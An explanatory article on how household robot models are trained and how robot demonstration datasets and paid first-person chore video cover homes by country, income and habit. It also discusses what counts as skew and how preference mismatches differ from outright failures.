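# Whose homes and habits household robot models are trained on

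## What do household robots learn from, and what would make that data skewed?

A household robot is a machine that does chores in a private home, such as clearing a table, washing dishes or folding clothes. Those people already own mostly do a single job, usually vacuuming. Companies now want to sell robots that can do many chores, and humanoid robots may arrive first in homes, according to The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think* (2026).

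Engineers can't write out in advance the movements for every cup and drawer, so the newer robots run on an embodied foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and used to control robots across many tasks. Much of that data consists of recordings of people and robots doing chores in particular places. The robot is then used in a different home, which may have another kind of sink or no sink at all.

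### From camera image to movement

The usual design is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides it into perception, "brain" and action. When someone tells a robot to put a cup in the sink, a vision encoder turns each camera image into numbers, a language model processes them along with the instruction, and a final component converts the result into movements of the arms and grippers. For the vision encoder and language model, engineers usually adapt an existing vision-language model trained on images and text from the web.

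*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent VLA from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The model has about five billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. About four billion of them started as Gemma3, an existing vision-language model, including 400 million in the vision encoder. A separate "action expert" with 860 million parameters produces movements 50 steps at a time, which is one second of motion on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 steps, then takes new images and predicts again.

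The model acquires its movements by imitation learning. A demonstration is a recording of someone doing a task, with the movements included, and training pushes the model to reproduce what the demonstrator did. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, an earlier model from the same company, give the standard objective, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(a,\,o,\,\ell)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, \ell)\big]$$

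Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $o$ is what the cameras and joint sensors recorded at a given moment, $\ell$ is the instruction, and $a$ is the short sequence of movements the demonstrator made next. $\pi_\theta(a \mid o, \ell)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to those movements. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the recorded movements as probable as possible on average.

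That average is taken over the demonstrations, so a type of kitchen that supplies one example in a hundred carries about a hundredth of the weight, however common it is in the world. *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning* (Londoño, Hurtado and colleagues, 2022) describes the result as bias at the level of the data, in which a model fitted to an unrepresentative sample does best for the groups that the sample covers best, because that is the easiest way to raise the overall score. The demonstrator's way of doing a task also counts as the right answer, because the objective has no term for whether anyone in the home wanted it done that way.

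*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) notes that several actions may suit the same situation. Modern models can represent more than one of them, and new camera images let a robot correct a slip, but neither feature teaches the robot about situations missing from the demonstrations. Training data can even override instructions. Ai and colleagues report that where a robot always did the same thing in a given setting, models often repeat it regardless of the instruction. In their recordings, robots clearing a table put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When the researchers asked for the reverse, π0.7 did markedly better than its predecessors, so designers can weaken this effect.

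### Four layers of data

NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) describes robot training data as a pyramid, with plentiful web data and human video at the bottom and scarce robot recordings at the top. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this shape to cost, since the more directly a kind of data can drive a robot, the more expensive it is to collect. Four layers matter for homes, and robots learn something different from each.

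The broadest layer consists of images and text from the web. Vision encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP learn from internet-scale collections of pictures paired with text, so this layer teaches what things look like and what people call them, but little about how to handle them. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) notes that recognising a new cup does not establish how to grip it. To test what the layer contributes, Black and colleagues trained a version of π0.5 without it. The difference was not statistically significant on whole chores in mock homes, but the version without web data did significantly worse when the robot had to pick out a named object of a kind absent from its robot training. So a household object that is rare on the web is a problem mainly where the robot recordings lack it too.

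Robots also learn from egocentric video, which is filmed with a camera on the head or chest and shows the wearer's hands at work. It shows how people use objects in real rooms, and in what order. It contains no robot movements, so researchers must reconstruct the path of the hands and translate it for a robot whose hands are different. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) measured how well such video transfers to robots. They chose a home that their robot data did not cover, filmed people tidying there for about three hours per task, and added the footage to the training of the robot model π0.5. Success at tidying the spice rack rose from 32% to 71%, and at tidying the top of a dresser from 25% to 50%.

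The egg-sorting test bears even more closely on household habits. The robot data showed eggs being put into cartons in no particular order, and only the human video showed people sorting them by colour into two cartons. Adding the human video raised sorting accuracy from 57%, little better than chance, to 78%. So a model can learn a household's rules from video, as well as what its kitchen looks like. The benefit appeared only in models that had already trained on varied robot data. The footage also came from the target home or showed the exact rule being tested, which makes the task much easier than learning from strangers' homes.

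Human video does not yet replace robot recordings. *EgoVLA* (2025), a model trained first on such video, still needed a moderate number of robot demonstrations before it could control a robot. But research is moving toward learning mainly from people, with a small amount of robot data added, according to *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026). If that continues, what robots learn will depend more on the homes of the people who wear the cameras.

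Robot demonstrations are the most direct layer because they record movements that a robot can make. They are usually collected by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely, such as with virtual-reality controllers or by moving a smaller copy of its arms. Every hour of recording requires a robot, an operator and someone to put the objects back. A cheaper variant, which Ye and colleagues count as a separate layer, gives people handheld grippers with cameras attached, so no robot has to be present. Among the datasets for which Ye and colleagues list hours, the largest robot collection has 3,591 hours, while the largest collection of human video, which mixes first-person and third-person footage, has 967,000.

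Much robot recording takes place in structured laboratories, as *RDT2* (2026) points out, though some teams record in homes. Teams often measure a dataset's variety by counting scenes. A scene is one workspace, such as a kitchen counter, and a home can contain several, so a scene count can overstate the number of homes. For π0.5, Black and colleagues recorded about 400 hours of wheeled robots doing chores in about 100 homes. They trained versions on 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations and tested them in rooms that were not in their training data. Results generally improved with the number of locations, and the 104-location version did about as well as one trained on the test rooms.

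This is good evidence that variety helps a robot in a new home. But the experiment varied the number of homes the model learned from and not the kind, so it cannot show how well the robot would work in a home unlike any of the 104.

Simulated homes make up the last layer. Software generates rooms and robot movements at almost no cost per example. In 11 hours, NVIDIA produced 780,000 simulated recordings, equal to 6,500 hours of demonstration. Such recordings teach a robot to cope with many arrangements of objects and furniture, but their physics is only approximate. In *RoboCasa365* (2026), adding simulated kitchens to a small set of real demonstrations raised average success on four tasks in a real kitchen from 61.8% to 79.8%. This layer contains only the homes its designers thought to build. *SimVLA* (2026), a system whose robot training is entirely simulated, uses five kitchen layouts: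 island, L-shaped, peninsula, single-wall and U-shaped.

A skew in one kind of training data may not appear in the others, and the data most like the finished robot's work can be a small share of the total. In the first phase of training π0.5, 2.4% of the examples came from wheeled robots doing household tasks.

### Skewed compared with which homes?

Here, training data is skewed if the homes in it differ from the homes where a robot is or could be used. This definition doesn't specify which of those homes to compare with, and the choice can determine whether the data counts as skewed.

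One way to judge skew is to compare the training data with the homes where robots are sold now, of which there are very few. *人形机器人出货量激增却难进家门* (Wu, 2026), a report for the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, cites industry figures of about 18,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in 2025. Of these, 36.8% went to entertainment and commercial shows, 24.6% to education and research, and a tiny share to household service. High-performance hardware costs 300,000 to 600,000 yuan. One Chinese maker, Qiyuan, opened pre-orders for two consumer models in August 2026. In the United States, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota* (Mielnik, 2026) reports, 1X plans to put its NEO humanoid into homes in late 2026 for $20,000, or $499 a month. The subscription comes to almost $6,000 a year, more than many of the world's households earn. Compared with the homes where robots are sold now, recordings from comfortable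 American and Chinese homes might show hardly any skew.

Compared with all the world's homes, the same recordings would be badly skewed. Reducing that skew can make the data less representative of the homes of a company's customers, as it would if the company paid people in a low-income country to film their own chores.

Measuring skew only against current buyers' homes is sensible for a buyer who wants to know whether a robot will work next month, but it can hide gaps in the data. It is hard to see how a robot fails a family that could not have bought it, yet companies sell where their products work. If a robot copes only with homes like those in its training data, it will end up mostly in such homes, and this measure will then show little skew whatever the data left out. Markets also change faster than datasets. Forecasts that Wu collects put the arrival of humanoids in homes three to five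 years away and mass adoption after 2030, and the models in use then may still be trained on recordings made today. Today's buyers also differ from one another, and a household that can pay $499 a month may still cook, store food and clean in ways that no demonstrator did.

### The same dishes in six kitchens

Homes that differ in one way often differ in others, so it is easy to blame the wrong difference for skewed data. Washing up after dinner is an example that separates these differences.

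Region, income and habit can each change how a household washes dishes. Many Finnish kitchens have a cupboard with slatted shelves above the sink, so a family in Helsinki might leave wet plates there to dry, while a Chicago family with the same income loads a dishwasher. In Lagos, one household might wash under a hot tap while a poorer one fills two plastic basins from a bucket, one for soap and one for rinsing. A robot whose demonstrations all begin with turning on a tap would have no example of how to start in the poorer home. Two neighbours with similar pay and identical kitchens could also differ in ways a photograph of the kitchens would barely show, if one keeps kosher and never lets the sponge for meat dishes touch the dairy ones, and the other uses a single sponge for everything.

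An affordance is something a given person can use an object for, such as sleeping on a mat. The owners of the two basins use them as a sink. A model whose training data shows basins only as laundry containers may name them correctly and still not use them to wash dishes.

A household's location and income affect a robot only by changing the home's objects, layout, routines, and utilities such as running water and power. A wealthy household in Lagos may resemble the training homes more closely than a poor one in Chicago does, and recordings from a new country add little if they come from the same kind of modern apartment. Researchers still rely on location and income labels because they are easier to collect than details such as a family's rule about sponges, which researchers can learn only by asking the family. The best-known dataset with these labels is Dollar Street, a collection of photographs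 of household objects labelled with country and monthly household income.

### Failing at the task, and doing it the wrong way

The Lagos basins and the kosher sponges lead to different kinds of failure. The basins lead to a performance gap, which is the difference in success or accuracy between groups of homes, in percentage points. If a robot finished the washing-up in 80 of 100 attempts in kitchens with a tap and in 45 of 100 in kitchens with basins (invented figures), the gap would be 35 points. Anyone watching could see the failures, and the obvious remedy would be to record more kitchens with basins.

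A preference mismatch is a task completed in a way the household does not want. For example, a robot might wash every plate in a kosher kitchen without breaking anything, but use the meat sponge on the dairy dishes. This would count as a success in an ordinary test. Black and colleagues score chores roughly by the share of steps completed, so putting half the dishes in the sink earns about 50%, and using the wrong sponge would not change the score. More recordings might not help if most of the added households own one sponge, because the robot needs to know what this particular family wants.

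Whether a mistake counts as a preference mismatch or a failure depends on how someone words the task. Using the wrong sponge is a preference mismatch if the instruction is "wash the dishes", but a failure if it is "wash the dairy dishes with the blue sponge". Kareer and colleagues' robot could pack eggs into cartons before it trained on the human video, so it was competent if judged on packing alone. They scored it on sorting because they had decided beforehand that the colours mattered.

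## Where were the robot demonstrations recorded?

Researchers record most robot demonstrations in laboratories, offices and mock apartments. A smaller share comes from real homes, many of them probably in the United States and China. None of nine well-known datasets published between 2018 and 2026 includes household incomes, so outsiders can't work out how much of the data comes from poorer homes.

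Researchers usually give a dataset's size in trajectories. A trajectory is a recording of one attempt at a task, and it may last only a few seconds. A team can record thousands at one table, so the number of trajectories is a poor measure of how many homes a robot has learned from.

### Six homes in 2018

Gupta, Murali and colleagues (2018) at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh made an early attempt to collect data outside the laboratory. In *Robot Learning in Homes*, they argued that laboratory recordings were too uniform, with plain backgrounds and the same few tabletops. The cheapest industrial arms cost over $20,000, so they built several wheeled robots with arms for less than $3,000 each and used them in six homes.

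The researchers scattered objects around, and these robots each drove about within a two-metre-wide area and tried to pick them up without anyone steering. This produced about 28,000 attempts labelled as successes or failures. The team then tested the trained model in three other homes, rented through Airbnb, on 20 new objects in four orientations each. It picked up the object in 62% of attempts, compared with 18% for a model trained on laboratory data and 29% for DexNet, a leading grasping system of the time. Gupta and colleagues attribute DexNet's low score partly to daylight, which made the cheap camera's depth measurements unreliable.

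The 18% figure exaggerates the effect of the setting, because the laboratory data came from a more accurate robot. A second test used the same cheap arm in both places and measured how well models predicted whether recorded grasps had worked. On recordings from homes, the model trained in homes was right 73% of the time, compared with 56% for the one trained in the laboratory. On laboratory recordings, both were right about 71% of the time.

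Gupta and colleagues don't state where the six homes were. Pittsburgh is a reasonable guess because the researchers worked there. The homes mainly supplied varied surfaces, lighting and backgrounds, and the robots learned nothing about how the residents did chores.

### Over a million trajectories from about 300 scenes

Most teams kept recording in their own laboratories. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) pooled 60 datasets from 34 laboratories at 21 institutions, covering 22 kinds of robot and more than a million trajectories.

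These trajectories come from very few places. *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a later dataset, counts 1.4 million trajectories in the collection but only 311 scenes, or about 4,500 trajectories per scene. About 73% of the trajectories come from two datasets, one of robot arms picking objects out of a bin (580,392 trajectories) and one of an arm pushing blocks around a table (442,226). When Khazatsky and colleagues used the collection for training, they left out the block-pushing data, partly because its scenes and tasks were repetitive.

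Many of the kitchens in Open X-Embodiment aren't in homes. One dataset, with 73,499 trajectories, shows robots moving 17 objects in Google's office kitchens. Another, with 61,153, comes from three office buildings. The collection's scene labels put real and toy kitchens in the same category, so they can't be used to calculate what share of the data was recorded in homes. Only four of the original datasets are labeled as other household environments. One is the dataset from the three office buildings, and another is an early version of BridgeData, which relies heavily on toy kitchens. The remaining two contain 570 trajectories in total.

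BridgeData V2, the larger successor to that early version, has 60,096 trajectories from 24 scenes. Most of the trajectories come from seven toy kitchens, fitted with some combination of small sinks, stoves and microwaves. A program controlled the robot for 9,731 of the trajectories, in which it picked things up and put them down, and people steered it for the rest. A robot can learn to put a pot in a sink by practising with a toy one, but the toy sink has no running water and is much more like the sink in a fitted kitchen than a washing-up area with two basins and a bucket.

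Trajectory counts can also mislead when they include each camera's view of the same attempt. RH20T, a dataset from a team led by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, reports about 110,000 robot recordings counted this way. Khazatsky and colleagues counted each attempt once and arrived at about 13,000, from seven tabletop scenes.

O'Neill and colleagues don't give a country for each recording, so the best available guide is where the authors worked. They list about 45 institutions in ten countries, and slightly more than half are American. The others are in Canada, Britain, Germany, Switzerland, Italy, Japan, South Korea, China and Australia. Some authors only helped to build the models, so a listed institution may not have recorded any data. The list is better evidence of where data wasn't recorded, since a laboratory that contributed data would normally have an author on the paper.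 None of the institutions is in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or South-East Asia.

### Who recorded DROID, and where?

DROID was meant to fix the lack of variety. Over 12 months, people at 13 institutions used 18 identical robot set-ups, each with a Franka Panda arm on a wheeled desk that they could roll into a new room. They steered the arm with virtual-reality controllers and typically moved on after about 20 minutes, or up to 100 trajectories. They recorded 76,000 successful trajectories, or 350 hours, from 564 scenes in 52 buildings, an average of about 135 trajectories per scene.

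The DROID dataset was recorded in 52 buildings, with an average of almost 11 scenes per building, so it covers far fewer homes than scenes. Some of the buildings are workplaces. Researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, wheeled the robot into the institute's kitchen and recorded it making coffee, according to Mila's web page *DROID*.

Khazatsky and colleagues describe the locations only as North America, Asia and Europe. However, they also name the people who collected the data or coordinated collection in each laboratory, and matching those names to affiliations identifies 12 of the 13 institutions:

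| Country | Institutions that appear to have recorded DROID |
|---|---|
| United States (9) | Stanford; UC Berkeley; Carnegie Mellon; University of Texas at Austin; University of Washington; Princeton; University of Pennsylvania; UC San Diego; Toyota Research Institute |
| Canada (1) | University of Montreal |
| United Kingdom (1) | University of Edinburgh |
| South Korea (1) | KAIST |
| Unidentified (1) | Possibly Columbia, UC Davis or Google DeepMind, the other affiliations listed |

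The data collectors were even more concentrated geographically. The paper lists more than 50, and all but five worked at American institutions. Of those five, two were in Montreal, two at KAIST in South Korea and one in Edinburgh. Some people may have recorded far more than others, so the share of scenes that are American may not be 90%. But the list suggests that the data is spread less evenly than "three continents" implies. The Asian recordings may all come from South Korea.

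Khazatsky and colleagues sorted the dataset's scenes by room type by giving an AI model, GPT-4V, one random image from each scene and asking it to choose a category. Three of the ten named categories are for workplaces: industrial offices, kitchens and dining rooms. Another three are for the same rooms in homes. The rest are bedrooms, bathrooms, living rooms, and hallways or closets, and a bathroom or hallway could be in either a home or a workplace. A chart in the paper shows the number of scenes in each category, but the paper gives no total for homes.

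The categories are also based on a certain kind of home. The instructions to GPT-4V define a bedroom as a room with a bed, and a living room by its couches, armchairs, coffee tables and televisions. A single room where a family cooks by day and rolls out sleeping mats at night would fit none of the categories well. The researchers checked a sample of the scenes that GPT-4V had labelled "other" and concluded that no major category was missing. This suggests DROID contains few such rooms, though the researchers weren't looking for them specifically.

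DROID's *Exploring the Dataset* lists a building name and a collector ID for each trajectory in the raw data, so researchers with the original recordings could study the locations more closely. The raw data has no field for country or income. The version prepared for training has no field for building or collector, and the features listed for NVIDIA's version of *DROID* (2026), a conversion released in April 2026 for training new models, don't include them either. A developer who used either of these versions could not easily check whether a robot did worse in some buildings than in others.

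### What did DROID's variety achieve?

Khazatsky and colleagues tested DROID on six tasks, from putting a bag of crisps on a plate in a laboratory to cooking lentils in one author's kitchen. For each task, they recorded 50 to 150 new demonstrations on site. They trained one version of the robot's model on these demonstrations alone, one on an equal mix of these and DROID, and one on an equal mix of these and Open X-Embodiment.

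The version trained with DROID had the highest average success rate, 22 percentage points above the next best version in familiar conditions and 17 points above it when the researchers changed the conditions. Each average is based on 60 attempts, ten per task. The researchers used only 40,000 DROID trajectories, compared with 400,000 from Open X-Embodiment.

Variety may not explain all of this lead, because the test robots had the same arms and cameras as the robots that recorded DROID, whereas Open X-Embodiment mixes many kinds of robot. A second experiment avoids this problem by comparing two samples of DROID. The researchers took 7,362 trajectories from the 20 scenes with the most recordings, and the same number at random from the whole dataset. On three tasks in changed conditions, the model trained on the random, more varied sample did better. Since both samples had the same amount of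 data and the same type of robot, the greater variety of scenes is the most likely reason.

The changes in these tests were small, however. The researchers added other objects to the table, swapped one brand of crisps for another, or moved a camera, and the robot had demonstrations from the place where it was tested. These results show that varied data helps a robot handle clutter and new objects in a place where its demonstrations were recorded. Black and colleagues' test of π0.5 in unfamiliar rooms is better evidence about new homes, but neither team compared richer homes with poorer ones or one country with another.

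### China's training centres and mock apartments

Chinese organisations have increased the amount of robot data by building places to record it. In 2025, AgiBot, a robotics company in Shanghai, released AgiBot World, a dataset of just over a million trajectories covering 217 tasks in more than 100 scenes. Unlike Open X-Embodiment, it comes from one organisation using one standard procedure. AgiBot used about 100 robots in a facility of roughly 4,000 square metres, fitted out to resemble homes, restaurants, shops, offices and factories. The domestic scenes are sets where employees work, rather than occupied homes.

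Chinese governments are paying for similar centres. In January 2025 a state-backed innovation centre opened a training ground in Shanghai where more than 100 humanoid robots can train at once. Another centre, in Beijing's Shijingshan district, reproduces settings such as production lines, homes and care facilities. Companies can share these centres instead of each paying to build its own.

In a mock apartment, operators can record all day, reset a room quickly, rearrange the furniture, change the objects and repeat a difficult movement until there are enough examples. But mock apartments, like simulated homes, contain only what their designers thought to build. This problem comes from the designers' choices rather than the method, because a centre could add a kitchen with a bucket and no tap, probably at little cost.

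The largest open Chinese dataset with substantial data from real homes was used to train *RDT2*, a model from Tsinghua University in Beijing. The researchers made about 100 handheld grippers, which people used to record about 10,000 hours of tasks in more than 100 homes. They paid some of these people to record in their own homes.

The demonstrations in this dataset were recorded in private homes, showrooms, mock apartments and nursing homes, according to the paper's appendix. The team also recorded people practising basic movements, such as grasping and lifting, in a facility with 50 workstations and more than 3,000 objects. The main text's description of the dataset as collected entirely "in the wild" is therefore not quite right. The paper calls the private homes a "significant component" but doesn't give their share of the 10,000 hours, the households' incomes or the country they are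 in. China is a reasonable inference from the university's location.

These recordings show people's own belongings, including over 1,000 different objects, but not necessarily their usual habits, because the researchers assigned the tasks. For one task, people were asked to wipe household surfaces with a slightly damp cloth for 20 minutes, vary the materials and movements, and prepare the objects beforehand. Other tasks left more room for choice, such as packing things into a backpack, a plastic bag or a basket, depending on what the person had.

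### What have companies disclosed about private homes?

Companies that record in private homes tend to disclose how much they recorded but little about the households. For π0.5, Physical Intelligence gave the approximate hours and number of homes, but no breakdown by income. Generalist, another American robotics company, said in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours of recordings from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces around the world. That is 27 times as many hours as the RDT2 dataset, and it could include a much wider range of households, but outsiders can't check this because Generalist didn't publish the number of homes or a list of countries.

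Some secrecy is understandable, since a video of someone's kitchen can reveal a lot about them, but a dataset can name a city without identifying anybody. Dobb-E, for which people recorded chores with a handheld tool, states that its homes are in New York.

The table below compares the main datasets. "Inferred" means the country comes from the authors' affiliations, not from a description of the recordings.

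| Dataset | Amount | Scenes | Buildings | Countries | Share in real homes | Location or income recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues (2018) | 28,000 grasps | Not given | 6 homes | United States (inferred) | All training data | Neither |
| RH20T (2023) | 13,000 trajectories | 7 | Not given | China (inferred) | None documented | Neither |
| BridgeData V2 (2023) | 60,096 trajectories | 24 | Not given | United States (inferred) | Small; mostly toy kitchens | Neither |
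| Open X-Embodiment (2023) | 1.4 million trajectories | 311 | Not given | Up to ten (inferred) | Not given; probably very small | Neither |
| Dobb-E (2023) | 5,600 trajectories | 216 | 22 homes | United States | All | City; no income |
| DROID (2024) | 76,000 trajectories; 350 hours | 564 | 52, including workplaces | United States, Canada, Britain, South Korea (inferred) | Not given | Building name; no income |
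| AgiBot World (2025) | 1 million trajectories | Over 100 | Mainly one facility | China | None documented; mock homes | Facility; no income |
| π0.5, wheeled robots (2025) | 400 hours | Not given | About 100 homes | United States (inferred) | Nearly all | Neither |
| RDT2 (2026) | 10,000 hours | Not given | Over 100 homes, plus other sites | China (inferred) | "Significant"; no figure | Neither |

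The homes counted for Gupta and colleagues, Dobb-E, DROID, π0.5 and RDT2 add up to about 280, even if every DROID building is treated as a home. That is a tiny sample of the world's housing, and the homes appear to have been chosen mostly because researchers or paid contributors had access to them. This selection is a bigger problem than the sample's size, because a few hundred homes chosen to cover many countries and incomes could reveal a great deal about where robots fail.

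Income is harder to infer than country. Many of the homes in the American datasets may belong to researchers and students, who are well off by world standards, but a student's shared flat is very different from the large house of a family that can afford a humanoid robot. The people the RDT2 team paid to record at home could be richer or poorer than their neighbours. The mock apartments have no household income, and the nearest equivalent would be that of a family that could afford to live in one.

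## Whose homes appear in the first-person video sold for robot training?

First-person video shows many more homes than robot demonstrations do, and in many more countries. Companies now pay people in India, Nigeria, China and dozens of other places to film themselves doing chores. These companies publish how many hours of video they have and which countries it comes from, but almost nothing about the households. Their recruitment methods and footage checks probably favour better-connected homes within each country.

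First-person household video grew from recordings by a few dozen university volunteers into a worldwide business in under ten years, partly because people can film in their own kitchens with a phone and a head strap.

### Volunteers who mostly lived near universities

Damen and colleagues (2018) introduced EPIC-Kitchens, at the time the largest collection of first-person video, in *Scaling Egocentric Vision*. They had 32 unpaid volunteers film themselves in their kitchens. Fifteen lived in Bristol, eight in Toronto, eight in Catania in Sicily, and one in Seattle. The researchers asked them to be alone in the kitchen, so the videos never show two people cooking together.

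*The EPIC-KITCHENS Dataset* (2020), a later paper on the same 55 hours of video, reports ten nationalities among the volunteers and describes their kitchen habits as highly diverse. That may be true of their cooking, but different nationalities don't make the kitchens themselves different. Someone who grew up in Greece or China and now rents a flat in Bristol may cook familiar dishes, but with a British hob and sink.

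Grauman, Westbury and colleagues (2021), in *Ego4D*, wanted a wider range of people, and noted that earlier datasets had relied largely on graduate students. Teams from Facebook and 13 universities collected 3,670 hours of video from 931 people in nine countries. Each team described how it found people and how much they recorded, so it's possible to add up the hours by country:

| Country | Hours | Share | Who wore the camera |
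|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 1,360 | 37% | 206 people in sets built in Facebook's laboratories (400 hours); many skilled workers around Pittsburgh (over 500 hours); groups of friends and households near three other universities |
| India | 660.5 | 18% | 138 people in five states, including farmers, blacksmiths and homemakers |
| Saudi Arabia | 453 | 12% | 66 members of one university's community, inside its compound |
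| Italy | 359 | 10% | 57 people, starting with relatives and friends of the research group |
| Colombia | 302.5 | 8% | 77 people from one university's community and their families and friends |
| United Kingdom | 262 | 7% | 82 people found through social media, university channels and word of mouth |
| Japan | 141 | 4% | 81 people from a temporary employment agency |
| Singapore | 51 | 1% | 40 people, mostly at social events |
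| Rwanda | Over 150 recorded, part of them released | About 2% at most | Craftspeople and day workers in Kigali |

The United States supplied twice as many hours to Ego4D as India did, but the dataset covers work, sport and travel as well as home life. About two-thirds of the American hours were either filmed on Facebook's sets (four mock apartments and two shops) or recorded in Pittsburgh, where the video largely shows people such as carpenters and mechanics at work. Some of the Indian hours show people making bricks by hand. Only the Tokyo team gives a clear figure for housework in people's own homes, which is 90 hours of cooking.

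The hours filmed in Saudi Arabia are the table's least reliable guide to national habits, because the camera wearers came from 20 countries and filmed in a compound with a golf course and two beaches.

Grauman and colleagues consulted an American government time-use survey to decide which activities to cover. The team in Kigali deliberately recorded tasks as Rwandans do them, such as washing clothes by hand. These recordings are among the most useful for a robot that might work in a home without appliances, but they make up one of the smallest parts of the dataset.

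Grauman and colleagues acknowledge that most of the camera wearers lived in cities or college towns. They report age, gender, country and occupation for about two-thirds of participants, but not income. A successor, *Ego-Exo4D* (2023), covers 13 cities in six countries. Its team in Hyderabad deliberately chose kitchens in households from a range of social and economic backgrounds, which researchers rarely do within one country.

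### Open datasets made for robots

Robots need to learn how hands move, but neither EPIC-Kitchens nor Ego4D came with detailed measurements of hand positions, so researchers who want them have often had to use video from laboratories. *OpenEgo* (Jawaid and Xiang, 2025) combines six datasets into 1,107 hours of video with hand positions in a single format. Three-quarters of those hours come from EgoDex, a dataset of people handling objects on tabletops. Jawaid and Xiang count 10 kitchens and 610 indoor rooms across the collection, but don't report countries or incomes.

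Three open releases from the past year or so were meant to offer more realistic recordings at a larger scale. The AI company Reka is publishing RekaDaily-10k in stages and has released 7,834 hours so far. It pays people to film in their own homes and workplaces "across multiple regions", which it doesn't name. Each video has a scrambled code for the person who filmed it, and Reka treats different codes as roughly equivalent to different environments, so a developer could estimate how many places the videos show. Reka records the lighting in some videos, but not the country or the household's income, and it removes GPS coordinates for privacy, so a developer would have to look for clues in the footage to tell where it was filmed.

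The company Ropedia advertises *Xperience-10M* (2026) as 10,000 hours of video with detailed body and hand tracking. Ropedia warns that the open version has "limited diversity and coverage" and exists mainly to show what its recordings are like. The company sells other datasets. Its description of the open version doesn't name any countries.

The Chinese retailer JD.com made the third dataset. *EgoLive* (2026) has 1,680 hours of video covering 346 tasks, recorded by recruited operators in real workplaces such as shops, pharmacies and home services. The paper doesn't name a country or city, though China seems most likely. If the home-service recordings show cleaners in their clients' homes, the rooms and belongings are real, but the cleaners may do tasks such as folding a duvet quite differently from the people who live there.

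Egocentric-10K, another large open dataset with a name similar to Reka's, has about 10,000 hours of video, all of it from factories. This video may teach a robot how to use its hands, but not what people keep in their kitchens.

Users of these three releases know less about where the recordings come from than Ego4D's users did five years earlier. Ego4D's teams were academics who had to explain their recruitment in a paper. The newer datasets come from companies, at least two of which also collect or sell such data commercially, so a detailed list of places and households could help their competitors.

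### From thousands of hours to millions

Most first-person video now goes directly to robot companies, and the public never sees it. Companies want the video partly because it seems to work. Yi (2026), in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人*, an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that NVIDIA used over 400,000 hours of it to train GR00T 2, a successor to GR00T N1, and that average progress on 72 tasks rose from 50% to 70%.

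Micro1, a company in Palo Alto, California, is one of the best-known suppliers. About 4,000 people in 71 countries send it more than 160,000 hours of video a month, according to Yang's 2026 CNN report, *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*. Memories.ai, a San Francisco startup, told Shao for *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (2026) that it collected over a million hours in a single month. In August 2026, the robot maker Figure launched Index, an app that pays ordinary people to film cooking, tidying and other everyday tasks.

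| Company | Reported scale | Countries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro1 | About 4,000 recorders; over 160,000 hours a month | 71 | Yang, 2026 |
| Figure | 37.5 million videos uploaded; 1.26 million app downloads | 112 | Yi, figures from October 2026 |
| Memories.ai | Over 1 million hours in its first month of testing; target of 10 million by March 2027 | Not given | Shao, November 2026 |
| JD.com | Plan for 10 million hours in two years, from up to 600,000 people | China | Yi, plan announced in April 2026 |

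These totals include a lot of work outside the home. Memories.ai collects video of people stocking shelves and repairing equipment, and JD.com's plan covers warehouses and shops as well as households. Neither company gives a separate figure for homes.

Hours of video are also a poor guide to the number of homes. Every month, Micro1 collects more than 40 times as much video as Ego4D contains in total, but from only about four times as many people. That is 40 hours per person per month, close to the company's minimum of 10 hours a week. After a few months, most of the new video may show kitchens that the company has already recorded many times.

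The number of countries can be just as misleading. Micro1 has 4,000 people in 71 countries, which could mean one person in each of 70 countries and 3,930 in the last. The real spread is surely more even, but the published figures don't show how much more. Figure's 112 countries appear to be those where people have downloaded its app, and many of those people may never have uploaded a video.

Even so, these videos are a real change from the robot demonstrations, because Micro1 recruits people in Nigeria, Argentina and India. A model trained on the videos could learn from homes that no robot has entered. MIT Technology Review's *The gig workers who are training humanoid robots at home* (2026) reports that Micro1 keeps its clients' names secret, even from the people who record for it, so it is much harder to find out whether any particular model was trained on them.

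### Cheap labour abroad and customers in America

Low wages encourage companies to record in poorer countries. Yang puts typical pay at $5 to $20 an hour, depending on the region, but some people earn less. A 25-year-old housewife in Chennai, India, earns 250 rupees an hour, or between two and three dollars (Dawn, 2026). She straps a smartphone to her head and films herself slicing mangoes. *From chopping vegetables to folding clothes, Indian workers are teaching AI-powered robots* (Devadasan, 2026) reports that her videos go to Objectways, a data company that supplies technology firms around the world.

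Pay depends on more than a country's income, though. A medical student in Nigeria told MIT Technology Review that Micro1 pays him $15 an hour, at least five times what the woman in Chennai earns.

Wages in the United States can be three times those in India or Vietnam, but some customers pay extra for video of American homes. Most customers expect to sell robots in the United States, and they assume that Americans will be among the first who can afford a humanoid robot. Objectways' founder, Ravi Rajalingam, told Yang that 90% of his customers are American. He says that Indian kitchens and brooms are very different from American ones, and that the right mix of homes depends on where the robots will go first.

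In NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026), an Objectways employee says that many Indians eat from stainless steel plates, which a robot can grip hard or drop without damage. If it gripped an American family's ceramic plate the same way, the plate could shatter. He was describing a risk, not a test result, but his example shows that skewed training data can disadvantage American households as well as Indian ones.

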